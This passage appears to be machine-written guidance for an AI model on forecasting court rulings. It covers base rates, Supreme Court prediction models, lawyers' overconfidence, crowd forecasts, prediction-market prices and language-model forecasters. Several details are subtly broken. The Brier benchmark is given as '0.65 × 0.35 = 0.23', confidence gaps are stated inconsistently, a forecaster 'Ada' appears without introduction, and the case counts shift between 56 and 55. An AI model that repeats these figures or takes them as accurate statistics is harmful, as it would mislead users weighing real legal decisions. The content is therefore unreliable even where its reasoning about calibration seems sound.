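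The 50% figure depends on demanding conditions, including that both sides have equal stakes and can forecast the outcome fairly well. A criminal defendant facing years in prison will pursue an appeal that a business would drop. Steven Shavell replied to the theory in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* (1996). Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, report that empirical tests support the selection effect but not a uniform 50% win rate. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, notes that even an observed rate of 50% could come from equal numbers of sure winners and sure losers.

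Disputes that reach a ruling tend to be less clear than disputes in general, and even this weaker claim is useful. If a user says the law is obviously on their side, but the opponent has paid lawyers for three years, the assistant should consider what reasons the opponent might have. It should also avoid applying court statistics to a dispute that nobody has filed, such as one between a landlord and tenant still arguing by email, because those statistics cover only disputes that people took to court.

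### Predicting Supreme Court votes

A base rate assigns the same probability to every case in a class. For decades, researchers have tried to improve on base rates with statistical models that use details of each case. Most of this work has been on the Supreme Court, where votes are public and the same nine justices decide the cases.

Theodore Ruger and colleagues published the best-known early attempt, *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project*, in 2004. Their model used six facts about a case: the circuit it came from, its subject, the type of petitioner, the type of respondent, whether the ruling below was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner made a constitutional claim. Stiglitz reports that it correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes in the Court's October 2002 term, well ahead of the legal experts it was tested against.

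In a 2017 article in *PLOS ONE*, Daniel Martin Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman described a model that used many more facts about each case and nearly two centuries of decisions. It correctly predicted 70% of case outcomes and 72% of individual votes.

These figures are less impressive when compared with always guessing "reverse". Stiglitz rebuilt both models and ran them on OT2024, where that guess would have been right in 73% of cases. The Ruger model, slightly simplified, got 72% right. The Katz model got 75%, or 73% when Stiglitz removed facts that nobody could have known at the time of the oral argument.

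Stiglitz's own model is a version of Llama 3.1 70B, a language model Meta released in 2024, further trained on Supreme Court cases. Its inputs come from the lower court's decision, the briefs, and the oral argument transcript. Other language models first turned these documents into a structured record covering the legal stakes, how often each justice questioned each side, and in what tone. Stiglitz left out news commentary and other people's forecasts. Stiglitz also left out the date of the ruling, because a long delay can suggest that the justices disagree.

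The model estimates the probability that each justice will vote to reverse in each case. A simulation then draws a set of votes from these probabilities 10,000 times, accounting for the tendency of justices to vote together. The estimated probability of reversal is the share of draws in which a majority votes to reverse. Stiglitz reduced every vote to "reverse" or "affirm", so the model could not have predicted that the Court would vacate the judgment in *Chatrie* instead of reversing it.

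The training cases ran from OT2010 to OT2023, and the test cases all came from OT2024. Cases in the same term share a political climate and a mood among the justices, so a model trained on some of a term's cases has an advantage in predicting the others. Some earlier researchers allowed this by shuffling the terms together before dividing the cases into training and test sets. Stiglitz's design prevents it, but the language models that summarised the filings may have been trained on data recent enough to include the outcomes.

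| OT2024 test | Full model | Model without oral argument | Always "reverse" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Votes predicted correctly | 74% | 70% | 65% |
| Cases predicted correctly, out of 56 | 46 (82%) | 40 (71%) | 41 (73%) |
| Affirmances it saw coming, out of 15 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The full model beat the constant guess by five cases. It also beat FantasySCOTUS, an online forecasting game whose players predicted 76% of outcomes correctly, by about three cases. That lead is only two cases in Stiglitz's breakdown by vote margin, which covers 54 cases. With leads this small, the ranking could easily change in another term.

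### How much better than the base rate

Accuracy doesn't measure how sure the model was, and Stiglitz's main advance was to check that too. The model's Brier score was 0.17 on votes and 0.16 on cases. Stiglitz compares the 0.17 with the 0.35 a forecaster would get by predicting with certainty that every vote would be to reverse, and concludes that the model's error is about half as large.

That is a soft target, because nobody who knew the base rate would claim certainty. A forecaster who gave every vote a 65% chance of reversal, or every case a 73% chance, would have scored

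votes: 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.23

cases: 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.20

These benchmarks use OT2024's own rates, which nobody knew in advance, but the long-run rate of 71% would also have scored 0.20 on cases. Compared with the benchmarks, the model reduced the squared error by about a quarter on votes and a fifth on cases. That is a real improvement over using the base rate alone, but a much smaller one than the comparison with 0.35 suggests.

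Stiglitz also measured calibration error. This measure groups the predictions into ten bands by stated probability and compares the average probability in each band with how often the predicted outcome occurred. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more predictions. For votes, the error was 0.058, so the stated probabilities were off by about six points on average. A low error does not by itself show skill, because a forecaster who said 65% every time would, like Ada, have had an error of almost zero.

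The case-level results are rougher because there were only 56 cases. Stiglitz used three bands instead of ten and got an error of 0.09. The model's average probability of reversal was about 65%, while the Court reversed 73% of the time. When the model was at least 75% confident about a case, it was right every time. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect to miss a few of those, so the model was either somewhat too cautious or lucky. Still, this is encouraging for users, because the confident forecasts were at least as reliable as their stated probabilities.

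Stiglitz takes these probabilities as support for Priest and Klein, since most were in the middle of the range and very few cases looked certain to lose. But a model with little predictive power would also put most cases near the base rate, so the bunching could reflect a weak model as much as close disputes.

Oral argument transcripts made the model much more accurate. Without them, it got fewer cases right than the constant guess, mostly because it usually predicted "reverse" and missed 12 of the 15 affirmances. The justices' questions helped most in predicting the votes of Justices Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, raising accuracy by at least ten points for each, but hardly helped with Justices Alito, Thomas, Barrett and Kavanaugh. Years earlier, Chief Justice Roberts had counted 28 cases and found that the side that got more questions lost 86% of the time.

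The justices' questions at oral argument can still be misleading. Feldman recalls that after the argument in *Chatrie*, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to allow geofence warrants. The government then lost. An assistant that has just read a transcript or news report of an argument should adjust its estimate but still give the base rate some weight.

*Chatrie* is also a criminal procedure case, and the model did worst in that area. It predicted only 6 of the 10 criminal procedure cases correctly, against 40 of the other 46. Ten cases are too few to show that this area is always harder. But the model gave these cases an average reversal probability of 54%, lower than in any other area with more than five cases. Its forecasts were therefore less confident where they were more often wrong, which can make them useful even in a hard area.

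A case's fame is a poor guide to how hard it is to predict. The model correctly predicted 90% of the cases that the Court decided in June, when many of the most controversial rulings come out, and 67% of those from March to May. According to Stiglitz, this is because controversial cases often divide the justices along familiar ideological lines. Technical cases that ended in lopsided votes were sometimes harder, and the model correctly predicted only one of the six unanimous affirmances.

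### Ordinary lawsuits

Few users have a case in the Supreme Court. The study by Lera and colleagues is more relevant to someone who is suing a contractor or defending against a claim by a former employer. They drew a random sample of 102,721 civil cases, filed from 1996 to 2022, from the state and federal courts of 12 states. At every filing in a case, they tried to predict whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle.

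A language model read each document and answered a fixed list of questions about it, such as the area of law, the amount claimed, and whether the court had ruled on a motion to dismiss. For every filing, the researchers also found the earlier cases with the most similar records and noted how often the plaintiffs had won. A second model, which combines many small decision trees, used the answers and these win rates to produce three probabilities. The researchers trained it on the earliest 80% of the cases and tested it on the latest 20%. Each prediction used only what was already on the record at that filing, and never the document that ended the case.

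The outcome the model rated most likely was correct for 61% of the test documents, compared with 45% for always guessing "settlement", the most common outcome. The five most useful inputs were all win rates in similar earlier cases. In effect, the model worked out a separate reference class for each lawsuit, and that class contributed more to the forecast than anything else in the file.

The model's most extreme forecasts were much more accurate than its average. Forecasts that gave the plaintiff more than a 90% chance of winning were right 97% of the time, and those that gave more than a 90% chance of losing were right 95% of the time. Only about one document in twenty received a forecast this extreme. Forecasts in the middle of the range were right about half the time.

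An assistant that never states more than 80% confidence about any lawsuit would therefore be underconfident in some of them. Lera and colleagues suggest that many clear cases are ones that nobody seriously contests, for example because the defendant never responds. If a user has sued over an unpaid invoice, holds a signed contract, and has heard nothing from the other side since serving the papers, an assistant that says only that "courts are unpredictable" would be ignoring good evidence.

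The outcomes need careful interpretation, though, because many private settlements reach the court's records only as a dismissal, which the study counts as a loss for the plaintiff. It recorded settlements in 34% of cases, while earlier researchers had estimated about two-thirds in two federal districts. Some plaintiffs whom the model correctly predicted would "lose" may therefore have received a settlement. The model's accuracy also fell to 54% when the researchers trained it in some states and tested it in others.

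The judge's identity may still matter even though information about judges and law firms added little to the study's forecasts, because the results of similar cases may already reflect the judge's effect. In the French custody rulings, Zambrano found that models trained on one judge's past decisions did better than a model trained on every judge's decisions, even though the general model had at least 20 times as many examples. French law gives those judges a list of factors to consider but doesn't say how to weigh them, so personal habits can matter more. An assistant should look up the judge when the law leaves a wide choice.

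### When more reading stops helping

A person who has read a long case file usually feels surer than one who has read the first ten pages. Lera and colleagues could check whether that feeling has any basis, because their model made a new forecast after every filing. They measured the uncertainty of each forecast by its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each of the three outcomes. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and about 1.10 when it gives each outcome one chance in three. A forecast of 70%, 20% and 10% has an entropy of about 0.80.

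Across all cases, average entropy rose from about 0.77 for the earliest documents to 0.88 for the latest, because easy cases end early and the late documents come only from long cases. Among cases of the same length, entropy stayed between 0.82 and 0.84 throughout. The long cases were hard to predict from the first filing, and later filings did not, on average, make them easier.

More detailed information about each filing also helped more in some cases than in others. A simple model that used only basic facts, such as the type of case and the parties, was right 58% of the time, only three points less than the full model. The two models rarely disagreed about the clearest cases, but when they did, the full model was right 90% of the time and the simple one 2%. In the most uncertain cases, they disagreed about 45% of the time, and neither was right more often than the other.

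The researchers could not tell whether these cases stayed uncertain because the law gave no clear answer or because the decisive facts never reached the public record. A user may have some of those facts, such as an email nobody has filed or an offer the other side made last week. Asking the user for them could help an assistant more than reading more motions.

The finding is also an average, and a single event can still change a forecast a great deal. The estimate should move at once if a judge dismisses half of the plaintiff's claims, or after oral argument in the Supreme Court, where the new information comes from the justices who will decide the case. A fourth brief that repeats the third is not a reason to change it. Suppose an assistant put a patent owner's chance of winning at 55% after reading the complaint and the answer, and at 80% after forty more filings. It should be able to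 identify the ruling or fact that justifies the increase, and return to about 55% if it can't.

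## Using the judgment of lawyers, crowds and prediction markets

An assistant that searches for news of a pending case will also find forecasts of the ruling. The lawyers in the case say they expect to win, professors comment on the oral argument, and traders bet on the result. Some of these people know things about the case that base rates don't reflect. The assistant should weigh their forecasts by how often similar forecasts have come true and whether the forecaster has a reason to sound sure.

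### Lawyers' confidence in their own cases

The most detailed evidence on lawyers comes from *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010). The researchers asked lawyers to pick a case they expected to go to trial within six to twelve months. Each lawyer named the minimum result that would count as a win and estimated the probability of doing at least that well. The researchers telephoned after the trial date to learn how the case had ended. They got both the forecast and the outcome from 481 lawyers in 44 US states, 70% of them in civil cases and the rest in criminal ones.

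On average, the lawyers gave themselves a 64% chance of reaching their goal, and 57% reached it. The gap looks small because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

| Stated chance of reaching the goal | Lawyers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–45% | 65 | Underconfident: predicted 27% on average, succeeded 48% of the time |
| 46–55% | 97 | Close to the forecast |
| 56–65% | 65 | Close to the forecast |
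| 66–75% | 119 | Overconfident |
| 76–85% | 80 | Overconfident |
| 86–100% | 55 | Overconfident: succeeded about 70% of the time |

The 70% figure comes from a summary by UC Irvine, where one of the researchers, Elizabeth Loftus, taught. Because the top band had only 55 lawyers, chance could have moved the figure by about 12 points either way, but even 82% would be lower than the confidence any of them had stated.

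The lawyers' confidence carried some information, since those in the top confidence band succeeded more often than those in the bottom one. But their confidence was at least 59 percentage points higher, while their success rate was only 22 points higher. A lawyer in this sample who claimed a 90% chance of success had a chance closer to 70%.

Lawyers for civil plaintiffs and for civil defendants both gave themselves a 65% chance of success on average. The defendants' lawyers succeeded 63% of the time and the plaintiffs' lawyers 52%, so plaintiffs' lawyers accounted for most of the overconfidence in civil cases.

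Lawyers with more than ten years in practice overestimated their chances by eight points, as did newer lawyers. The experienced group predicted 63% on average and succeeded 55% of the time, while the newer group predicted 65% and succeeded 57% of the time. The researchers suggest that experienced lawyers may take harder cases, but the follow-up calls support another explanation, that lawyers remember some losses as wins and so have little reason to lower their next estimate. In those calls, 66% said they had met their minimum goal, nine points more than the share who had met the goal they originally stated. Marijke Malsch's 1990 study of Dutch criminal lawyers found better calibration among specialists, so repeated practice with similar cases may improve calibration more than years of experience alone.

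The researchers also tested whether lawyers would be less overconfident if they first thought of reasons they might fail. They asked 212 of the lawyers to do this before giving a probability, while 269 gave a probability first. Both groups averaged 64.3%, and in both groups the confident lawyers were overconfident. Eighteen lawyers declined to name any reason. So when a lawyer's article lists the risks and then predicts victory, the list gives an assistant little reason to trust the prediction.

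These lawyers were all predicting whether they would meet their own goals in their own cases, so the study doesn't show how well a lawyer would predict a stranger's case. It is also only partly about rulings, since 59% of the 481 cases settled and 31% went to trial. A lawyer can influence a settlement, and can miss a goal by setting it too high. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues compare lawyers with weather forecasters, who can't influence the weather and have little stake in it.

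### What taking a side does

Lawyers might be overconfident because arguing for a client distorts their judgment, or because lawyers who overrate a claim are more likely to accept the client. Zev Eigen and Yair Listokin pointed out in 2012 that studies of practising lawyers cannot separate these explanations, since lawyers partly choose which side they work for. Experimenters can separate them by assigning the sides at random.

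George Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) and Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995) had students play the plaintiff or the defendant in a dispute about facts. After half an hour of preparation, the students tended to overrate their assigned side, and negotiations broke down as a result. In Priest and Klein's theory, the same gap between the two sides' estimates sends cases to trial.

In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) had 391 law students stage a Supreme Court argument on a question of law from a real insider-trading case, *United States v. Newman*. In each group of three, one student argued for the government, one argued for Newman, and one played a justice. Most learned their role less than an hour before the exercise ended. Over half of the students who had argued for the government then predicted that it would win, compared with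 under a fifth of those who had argued for Newman. The share among students who had played justices fell in between.

The real Supreme Court declined to hear *Newman*, so nobody can say what the government's true chance was. The experiment still reveals bias, because the case had only one true probability and two randomly chosen groups whose predictions differ this much cannot both be right about it. The experiment does not show which group was further off.

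In the last two semesters, Spamann showed half the students a reminder that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers. The reminder had no detectable effect. Babcock and colleagues had more success in 1997 when they asked people to write down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suspect that this exercise works in simulations but fails in practice because lawyers care more about real cases.

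The bias also affects the figures lawyers put on a case. *Optimistic Overconfidence*, a study of law students that reviews earlier research on the profession, notes that plaintiffs' lawyers often demand more to settle than they later win at trial. In arbitration where the arbitrator must pick one side's offer, both sides tend to expect the arbitrator to choose theirs. An assistant should not treat a reported settlement demand as an estimate of what a claim is worth.

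### Experts without a client

Lawyers and professors who have no role in a case escape these pressures, but they can still predict badly. In the Supreme Court Forecasting Project, Ruger and colleagues asked legal experts to predict October 2002 term cases in their own fields before oral argument, using any information they liked. The experts were right about 59% of the time, while the project's statistical model was right 75% of the time. In most recent terms, someone who always predicted "reverse" would have done better than the experts did.

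The experts predicted individual justices' votes about as well as the model did, with roughly two-thirds correct for each. They could still do worse on case outcomes because some votes matter more than others. A forecaster who predicted eight of the nine votes correctly in every 5–4 case, but always missed the deciding one, would get 89% of the votes right and none of the cases. The experts predicted most of the justices well but did worse on those in the middle of the Court, who decided the close cases.

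The test covered a single term more than twenty years ago, and most of those justices have since left. An assistant can still learn from it how to use expert commentary. A specialist may be excellent at explaining what a case is about, or which argument worries a particular justice, but poor at predicting who will win.

### Why averaging helps

Combining many forecasts usually works better than picking one forecaster, because some of their errors cancel out. For any single case,

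squared error of the average forecast = average squared error − average squared distance from the average forecast

Suppose three people put the chance of reversal at 50%, 70% and 90%, and the court reverses. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. The average forecast, 70%, has a squared error of 0.09. The difference of 0.027 comes entirely from the disagreement between the three. The average forecast's squared error can therefore never exceed the average of the individual squared errors, although one person can do better than the average forecast, as the third did here.

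Averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares. If a hundred people read the same report that an argument went well for the government, and the report is wrong, their average will be wrong too. An average can also be too close to 50%. Ten people might each say 70% because each has found a different reason to expect reversal, when all ten reasons together could justify 90%. Jonathan Baron and colleagues showed in 2014 that moving such averages further from 50% can improve them.

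For the US Supreme Court, the best-known crowd is FantasySCOTUS, a free game whose players can enter predictions at any time until the ruling, so they can use the oral argument, which Ruger's experts could not. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024*, the crowd's accuracy was 76% in October Term 2024, down from 83% the term before. With 55 cases, chance could move the figure by about 11 points either way, so the drop may be due to chance. The crowd got only about two more cases right than it would have by always guessing "reverse".

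The term's winner, a political science student with no legal training, scored 4,840 of a possible 4,950 points, equivalent to predicting about 98% of the justices' votes. Nobody could have known beforehand which player to follow, so the score is weak evidence of how predictable the Court is. The winner's method is more useful. The winner paid most attention to friendly questions, because justices often challenge both sides but rarely ask a helpful question of the side they will vote against. An assistant reading a transcript could also give friendly questions the most weight.

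The share of players who predict reversal can be much higher than the probability of reversal. If a hundred players each think reversal is 60% likely, they will all pick "reverse", and the site will show unanimity about a case that is close to a coin toss. The size of the crowd also matters, and the game's founder writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026) that interest has faded and that he now maintains it "mostly as a novelty".

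### How a market price becomes a probability

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract on reversal costs 40 cents, someone who puts the chance at 50% will buy because they expect to get back 50 cents on average, while someone who puts it at 30% will sell. Their trades move the price until buying and selling balance, and people read a price of 40 cents as a 40% probability.

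Several things can make that reading slightly wrong:

- Buyers and sellers quote different prices. If the best bid is 36 cents and the best offer is 44, the midpoint of 40 is usually a better estimate than the last trade.
- People who bet more move the price more, so it need not match what the average trader believes.
- A trader may not want to pay 97 cents in December for a near-certain dollar in July, because the money could earn interest elsewhere.
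- Trading costs money. Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, charges 7 cents × p × (1 − p) per contract, where p is the price in dollars. The fee is highest at a price of 50 cents, where it comes to 1.75 cents.

These effects are usually worth a few cents. Researchers have recently tested whether prices match outcomes, using hundreds of millions of trades.

### How well calibrated the markets are

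Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes for 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and on Polymarket, an exchange that runs on a blockchain. Prices for sports and cryptocurrencies were close to the true frequencies overall, but prices for political events were too close to 50%. Favourites won more often than their prices implied, and outsiders won less often. Le corrects for this with a formula:

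corrected probability = pᵇ ÷ (pᵇ + (1 − p)ᵇ)

Here p is the price, and b measures how far prices sit from the true frequencies. When b is 1, the price needs no correction. When b is above 1, prices are too cautious. For political contracts on Kalshi about a week before the outcome, b was 1.83, which turns a price of 70 cents into a probability of about 83%. (This version leaves out a second term, which corrects for any general tilt towards "yes" or "no".)

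Political prices on Kalshi had the worst calibration of the six categories but the best Brier score, 0.119, compared with 0.156 to 0.185 for the others. Their probabilities were too close to 50%, but they scored best because they distinguished so well between events that would happen and events that would not. A user can therefore trust such a price more to show which outcome is likelier than to give its exact probability.

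Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, found a similar pattern among Polymarket's most extreme prices. Across 588 million trades, people who bought contracts for under 10 cents and held them to the end lost 19 cents of every dollar. At that rate, a contract priced at 8 cents would have been worth about 6.5 cents. People who paid 90 cents or more gained just under 1 cent per dollar.

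The size of this bias is uncertain because the result depends heavily on a few heavily traded events. Weighting every contract equally shrank the loss on long shots to 6 cents per dollar. Grouping related contracts into events and weighting the events equally turned the loss into a gain of 4 cents. For political contracts, both of the study's main methods showed losses on long shots and gains on favourites.

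Neither study has a separate category for court rulings, so an assistant should not automatically apply the political correction to them. Among Le's political contracts, those about the Trump administration may be the most similar to many Supreme Court cases. For these, b ranged from 0.54 to 1.64 depending on how much time was left, so a 70-cent price could mean a probability anywhere from 61% to 80%. It is safer to report the uncorrected price as a rough estimate.

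Other comparisons also come mostly from outside the law. Fortune (2026) reports a working paper that found Kalshi's inflation and unemployment forecasts about as accurate as the Bloomberg consensus, a summary of economists' forecasts. Kalshi's own study of inflation forecasts put its market's error 40% below that of the consensus. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* found that the averaged forecasts of the company's own forecasters were more accurate than Polymarket's on central-bank decisions. Kalshi and Good Judgment each had an interest in the result of their own study.

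Semafor's *Kalshi banks on its predictions' accuracy* (2026) describes a study in which the exchange Kalshi was most accurate on elections and economic indicators. Traders can use polls to predict elections and a long record of past figures to predict economic indicators. When they bet on a Supreme Court ruling, they have briefs and one public argument, after which nine justices decide in private. Kalshi's accuracy on elections is therefore only weak evidence that it will be accurate on rulings.

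Even election prices can be inconsistent. DL News reports on research covering every political market on three exchanges during the last five weeks of the 2024 US election campaign. Prices for mutually exclusive outcomes sometimes moved in the same direction, which makes it hard to read each price as a probability.

### Thin trading and small print

Traders put more than $10 million into contracts on the 2025–26 tariff case, but most pending cases have no market, and many markets are tiny. In Le's data, half of Kalshi's contracts had 47 or fewer trades in total. With so few trades, the latest price may be several days old or come from one person with a strong opinion. If the price predates the oral argument, it doesn't reflect anything the justices said there.

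A sudden jump in a prediction market price is hard to interpret. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2026) reports that one large bet on María Corina Machado raised her price on Polymarket from 4% to 73% twelve hours before the announcement of the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize. She won, and the bettor may have found a draft of the announcement on the prize's website. An equally large bet by someone with no inside information could have looked the same until the announcement. If the price of a Supreme Court contract jumps on a day with no news, an assistant can report the jump but should not invent a reason.

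A price also refers only to the event its contract defines. Astral Codex Ten describes a Polymarket contract on whether the United States would invade Venezuela. In January 2026, American forces bombed the country and captured its president, but the contract paid out as "no" because its criteria required an offensive intended to establish control over territory. Kalshi's staff decide whether a contract's criteria have been met, while Polymarket leaves that decision to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency.

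Court rulings can easily make similar-sounding contracts resolve differently. In *Jouppi*, the justices could vacate the Alaska judgment without saying whether taking the plane was an excessive fine. A contract on whether the Court "rules for Jouppi" might then resolve to "yes", while one on whether the Court "finds the forfeiture unconstitutional" would resolve to "no". A contract's deadline also affects its price. If Jouppi has a 70% chance of winning and there is a 90% chance that the ruling comes before the contract expires, a fair price for a $1 contract is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 cents, assuming that the timing and the result are unrelated. An assistant that quotes 63% as Jouppi's chance of winning has confused it with his chance of winning before the contract expires.

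The availability of prediction market prices may itself depend on a court ruling. Appeals courts disagree about whether federal or state law governs these markets, and the dispute may be heading for the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *Prediction Markets' High Court Clash Looks More Imminent*.

### Citing other people's forecasts

No study has compared lawyers, neutral experts, crowds and markets on the same set of recent rulings, so an assistant has no tested formula for weighting them. The evidence does support some rules for quoting them:

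1. Name the forecaster and any role they have in the case. "Experts say Jouppi will win" misleads the reader if the expert is Jouppi's lawyer.
2. Give the date of the forecast, and say whether it came before or after the oral argument.
3. Say what a number measures. It may be a person's own probability, the share of players who chose an outcome, or a market price. For a price, add the exact question and the amount of trading.
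4. Give almost no weight to a party or its lawyer predicting victory. The other side's lawyer is usually predicting the opposite, so the statement hardly separates winners from losers.
5. Use the parties' lawyers for facts that a document can confirm, such as what they have asked the court to do. Take them more seriously when they admit a weakness, because the admission goes against their interest.
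6. Don't count the same evidence twice. After an argument, the news reports, the crowd and the market may all be reacting to the same few questions from the bench.

A reply to the Alaska pilot could then say, with an invented price: "On 4 December, three days after the argument, traders on Kalshi put the chance that the Court reverses or vacates the judgment at about 60%. That is only a rough guide, because only 200 trades had taken place. Jouppi's lawyer has asked the Court to send the case back to Alaska, so Jouppi may not get the plane back straight away even if he wins."

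## How well language models forecast rulings

An assistant can also read the briefs and the argument transcript and make its own forecast. Stillwell and Harrington (2026) ran the broadest test of whether general-purpose language models do this well. In *Predicting the Court*, they asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to predict every case argued in OT2025, so they could not pick cases that made the models look better or worse.

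The models predicted some aspects of the decisions with "surprising accuracy", but Stillwell and Harrington concluded that the usual measures overstated the models' skill. Much of their success in predicting individual justices' votes came from following the Court's usual divisions. Republican presidents appointed six of the justices and Democratic presidents three, and a forecaster who knows only this can get many votes right.

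In ten hypothetical cases, the lower court reached a liberal result. A forecaster who reads none of them predicts in every case that the six Republican appointees will vote to reverse and the other three to affirm.

| What the Court did | Cases | Votes predicted correctly | Winners predicted correctly | Vote splits predicted correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversed 9–0 | 5 | 30 of 45 | 5 | 0 |
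| Reversed 6–3 on ideological lines | 3 | 27 of 27 | 3 | 3 |
| Affirmed 9–0 | 2 | 6 of 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 63 of 90 (70%) | 8 | 3 |

This forecaster correctly predicts 70% of the votes and 80% of the winners, not far below the 74% and 82% that Stiglitz reported for a model trained specially for the task. But it mispredicts how the Court divided in seven of the ten cases, and has learned nothing about any of them.

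The four models made a milder version of the same mistake. They predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court then decided on narrow, often technical grounds. A June 2024 ruling from an earlier term shows how this can happen. The justices unanimously threw out a challenge to the abortion pill mifepristone because the doctors and groups suing had no right to bring the case. A forecaster who predicted a 6–3 split because the case involved abortion would have been wrong about both the vote and the legal ground.

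For most users, a mistake about the legal ground for a ruling matters more. Someone who hears "6–3, along ideological lines" expects a ruling that settles the political question. If the Court instead finds a defect in the lawsuit, the question stays open, and another plaintiff may raise it.

### Is the Court too predictable, or not predictable enough?

Justice Sotomayor thinks AI's success in forecasting the Court "shows we're way too predictable", according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings*. The founder of FantasySCOTUS, who helped build a statistical model that got 70% of cases right, writes in The Volokh Conspiracy that AI agents now do far better. But Sarah Isgur, the editor of SCOTUSblog, writes in *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* that language models are "notoriously bad" at predicting the Court.

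Isgur gave a popular AI model the briefs from each case in OT2024 and compared its predictions with the results.

| Vote | Share of cases the model predicted | Actual share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimous | 21% | 42% |
| 6–3 | 42% | 15% |

The figures support the finding about ideological splits, though they come from a different Court term and probably a different model. They don't support Isgur's broader claim, because they measure how well the model predicted the margin, not the winner. A model that predicts a 6–3 reversal in a case that ends in a 9–0 reversal has still predicted the winner correctly. Isgur doesn't say how often the model did that.

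Isgur's explanation is that models repeat what people write about the Court. One study found that the use of words such as "liberal", "conservative", "Democrat" and "Republican" in coverage of the Court tripled between 1980 and 2023. News outlets also write most about the cases that divide the justices. KION's *It's a 6-3 Supreme Court* (2026) reports Justice Barrett's complaint that the press ignores how often the justices agree. By late June 2026 the Court had decided more than half of its 46 OT2025 cases unanimously, though that share probably fell by the end of the term, since many of the most divisive rulings come last. Isgur's explanation is plausible, but her test can't confirm it because the test did not compare models trained on different coverage.

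A forecast can correctly predict a 6–3 ruling but be wrong about which justices vote each way. Isgur points out that the Court ruled against President Trump 6–3 both on sending the National Guard to Illinois and on tariffs. Justice Kavanaugh voted against Trump in the Illinois case and for him in the tariff case. Justice Gorsuch did the reverse, and the other seven took the same side in both cases.

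### SCOTUSbot and other forecasts made in advance

The Economist has run a forecaster, SCOTUSbot, since summer 2025. Smith describes the original version in *No judicial drones*. The magazine gave the bot the briefs and the oral argument transcript and ran each case ten times. The bot produced vote counts, explanations and mock majority opinions. It sometimes analysed the wrong case, and in one case without a transcript its answers became "unhinged". In another, it predicted an ideological 6–3 split that did not happen, although the justices it predicted would dissent did write separately.

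The 2026 version builds a "digital twin" of each justice from their votes, speeches and writings, according to The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* (2026). That article appeared on 28 May, a month before the rulings in two of the term's most prominent cases: *Trump v. Barbara*, on the birthright citizenship order, and *Trump v. Cook*, on Trump's attempt to remove Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook. An earlier Economist article, *Our prediction for how SCOTUS will rule on birthright citizenship* (2026), forecast the *Barbara* ruling from the briefs alone.

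| Case | Date published | SCOTUSbot's forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Trump v. Barbara* | 2 April 2026 | Trump loses 5–4 or 6–3 | Trump lost 6–3 |
| *Trump v. Barbara* | 28 May 2026 | Trump loses 8–1 | Trump lost 6–3 |
| *Trump v. Cook* | 28 May 2026 | Trump loses 7–2 or 6–3 | Trump lost, with four justices dissenting |

SCOTUSbot predicted the right winner each time. This was not difficult in *Barbara*, since a Washington Post analysis had called the administration's chances extremely low before the argument, as Feldman recalls. Both forecasts from May predicted more agreement among the justices than there was, the opposite of the error in the larger tests. The chatbot Grok made a similar mistake in *Barbara*. In a conversation published nearly a year before the ruling, it predicted that Justices Thomas and Alito would uphold birthright citizenship, but both dissented, according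 to JURIST's *How Would a Newborn Declare Allegiance?* (2026).

The dissents in *Cook* suggest one reason. According to a summary by the law firm Dorsey (2026), only Justice Thomas would have held that Trump had adequate cause to remove Cook. Justices Alito, Gorsuch and Barrett objected mainly that the Court was settling hard questions too early, on the limited record of an emergency application. A forecaster who asked only whether Cook's removal was lawful could easily have missed three of the four dissents. Procedural questions can therefore lead justices to agree or split in ways a model does not expect.

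The Economist also invited people to compete with the bot, through the Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* (2025). The results don't seem to have been published. In the site's question *In Trump v. Barbara, will the Supreme Court rule* (2025), the crowd at one point put the chance that the Court would find the order lawful at about 27%. The Court did not, so that forecast earned a Brier score of 0.27², or 0.07. SCOTUSbot's "8–1" can't receive a Brier score because it doesn't include a probability. The Economist could have published the same predicted vote whether it was 55% or 95% sure that Trump would lose.

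A full set of results would not have shown much either, because the challenge covered only a handful of cases. Luck matters even in much longer contests. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that a forecaster with a lot of random error would beat a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments.

A single correct prediction is even weaker evidence. AlterNet's *I told you so* reports that Seth Chandler, a law professor, won a $1 bet when an AI-drafted opinion correctly predicted the 6–3 conservative majority in *Trump v. CASA*. Always predicting that split in political cases would also have won the bet.

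### Which tests were real forecasts

A model can appear to predict a ruling that it has already read about. Researchers can prevent this by publishing the forecast before the decision, and nearly prevent it by using a model older than the case.

| Test | When the models answered | Could the outcome have leaked? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SCOTUSbot on *Barbara* and *Cook* | Weeks before the rulings | No |
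| Grok on *Barbara*, in JURIST | Nearly a year before the ruling | No |
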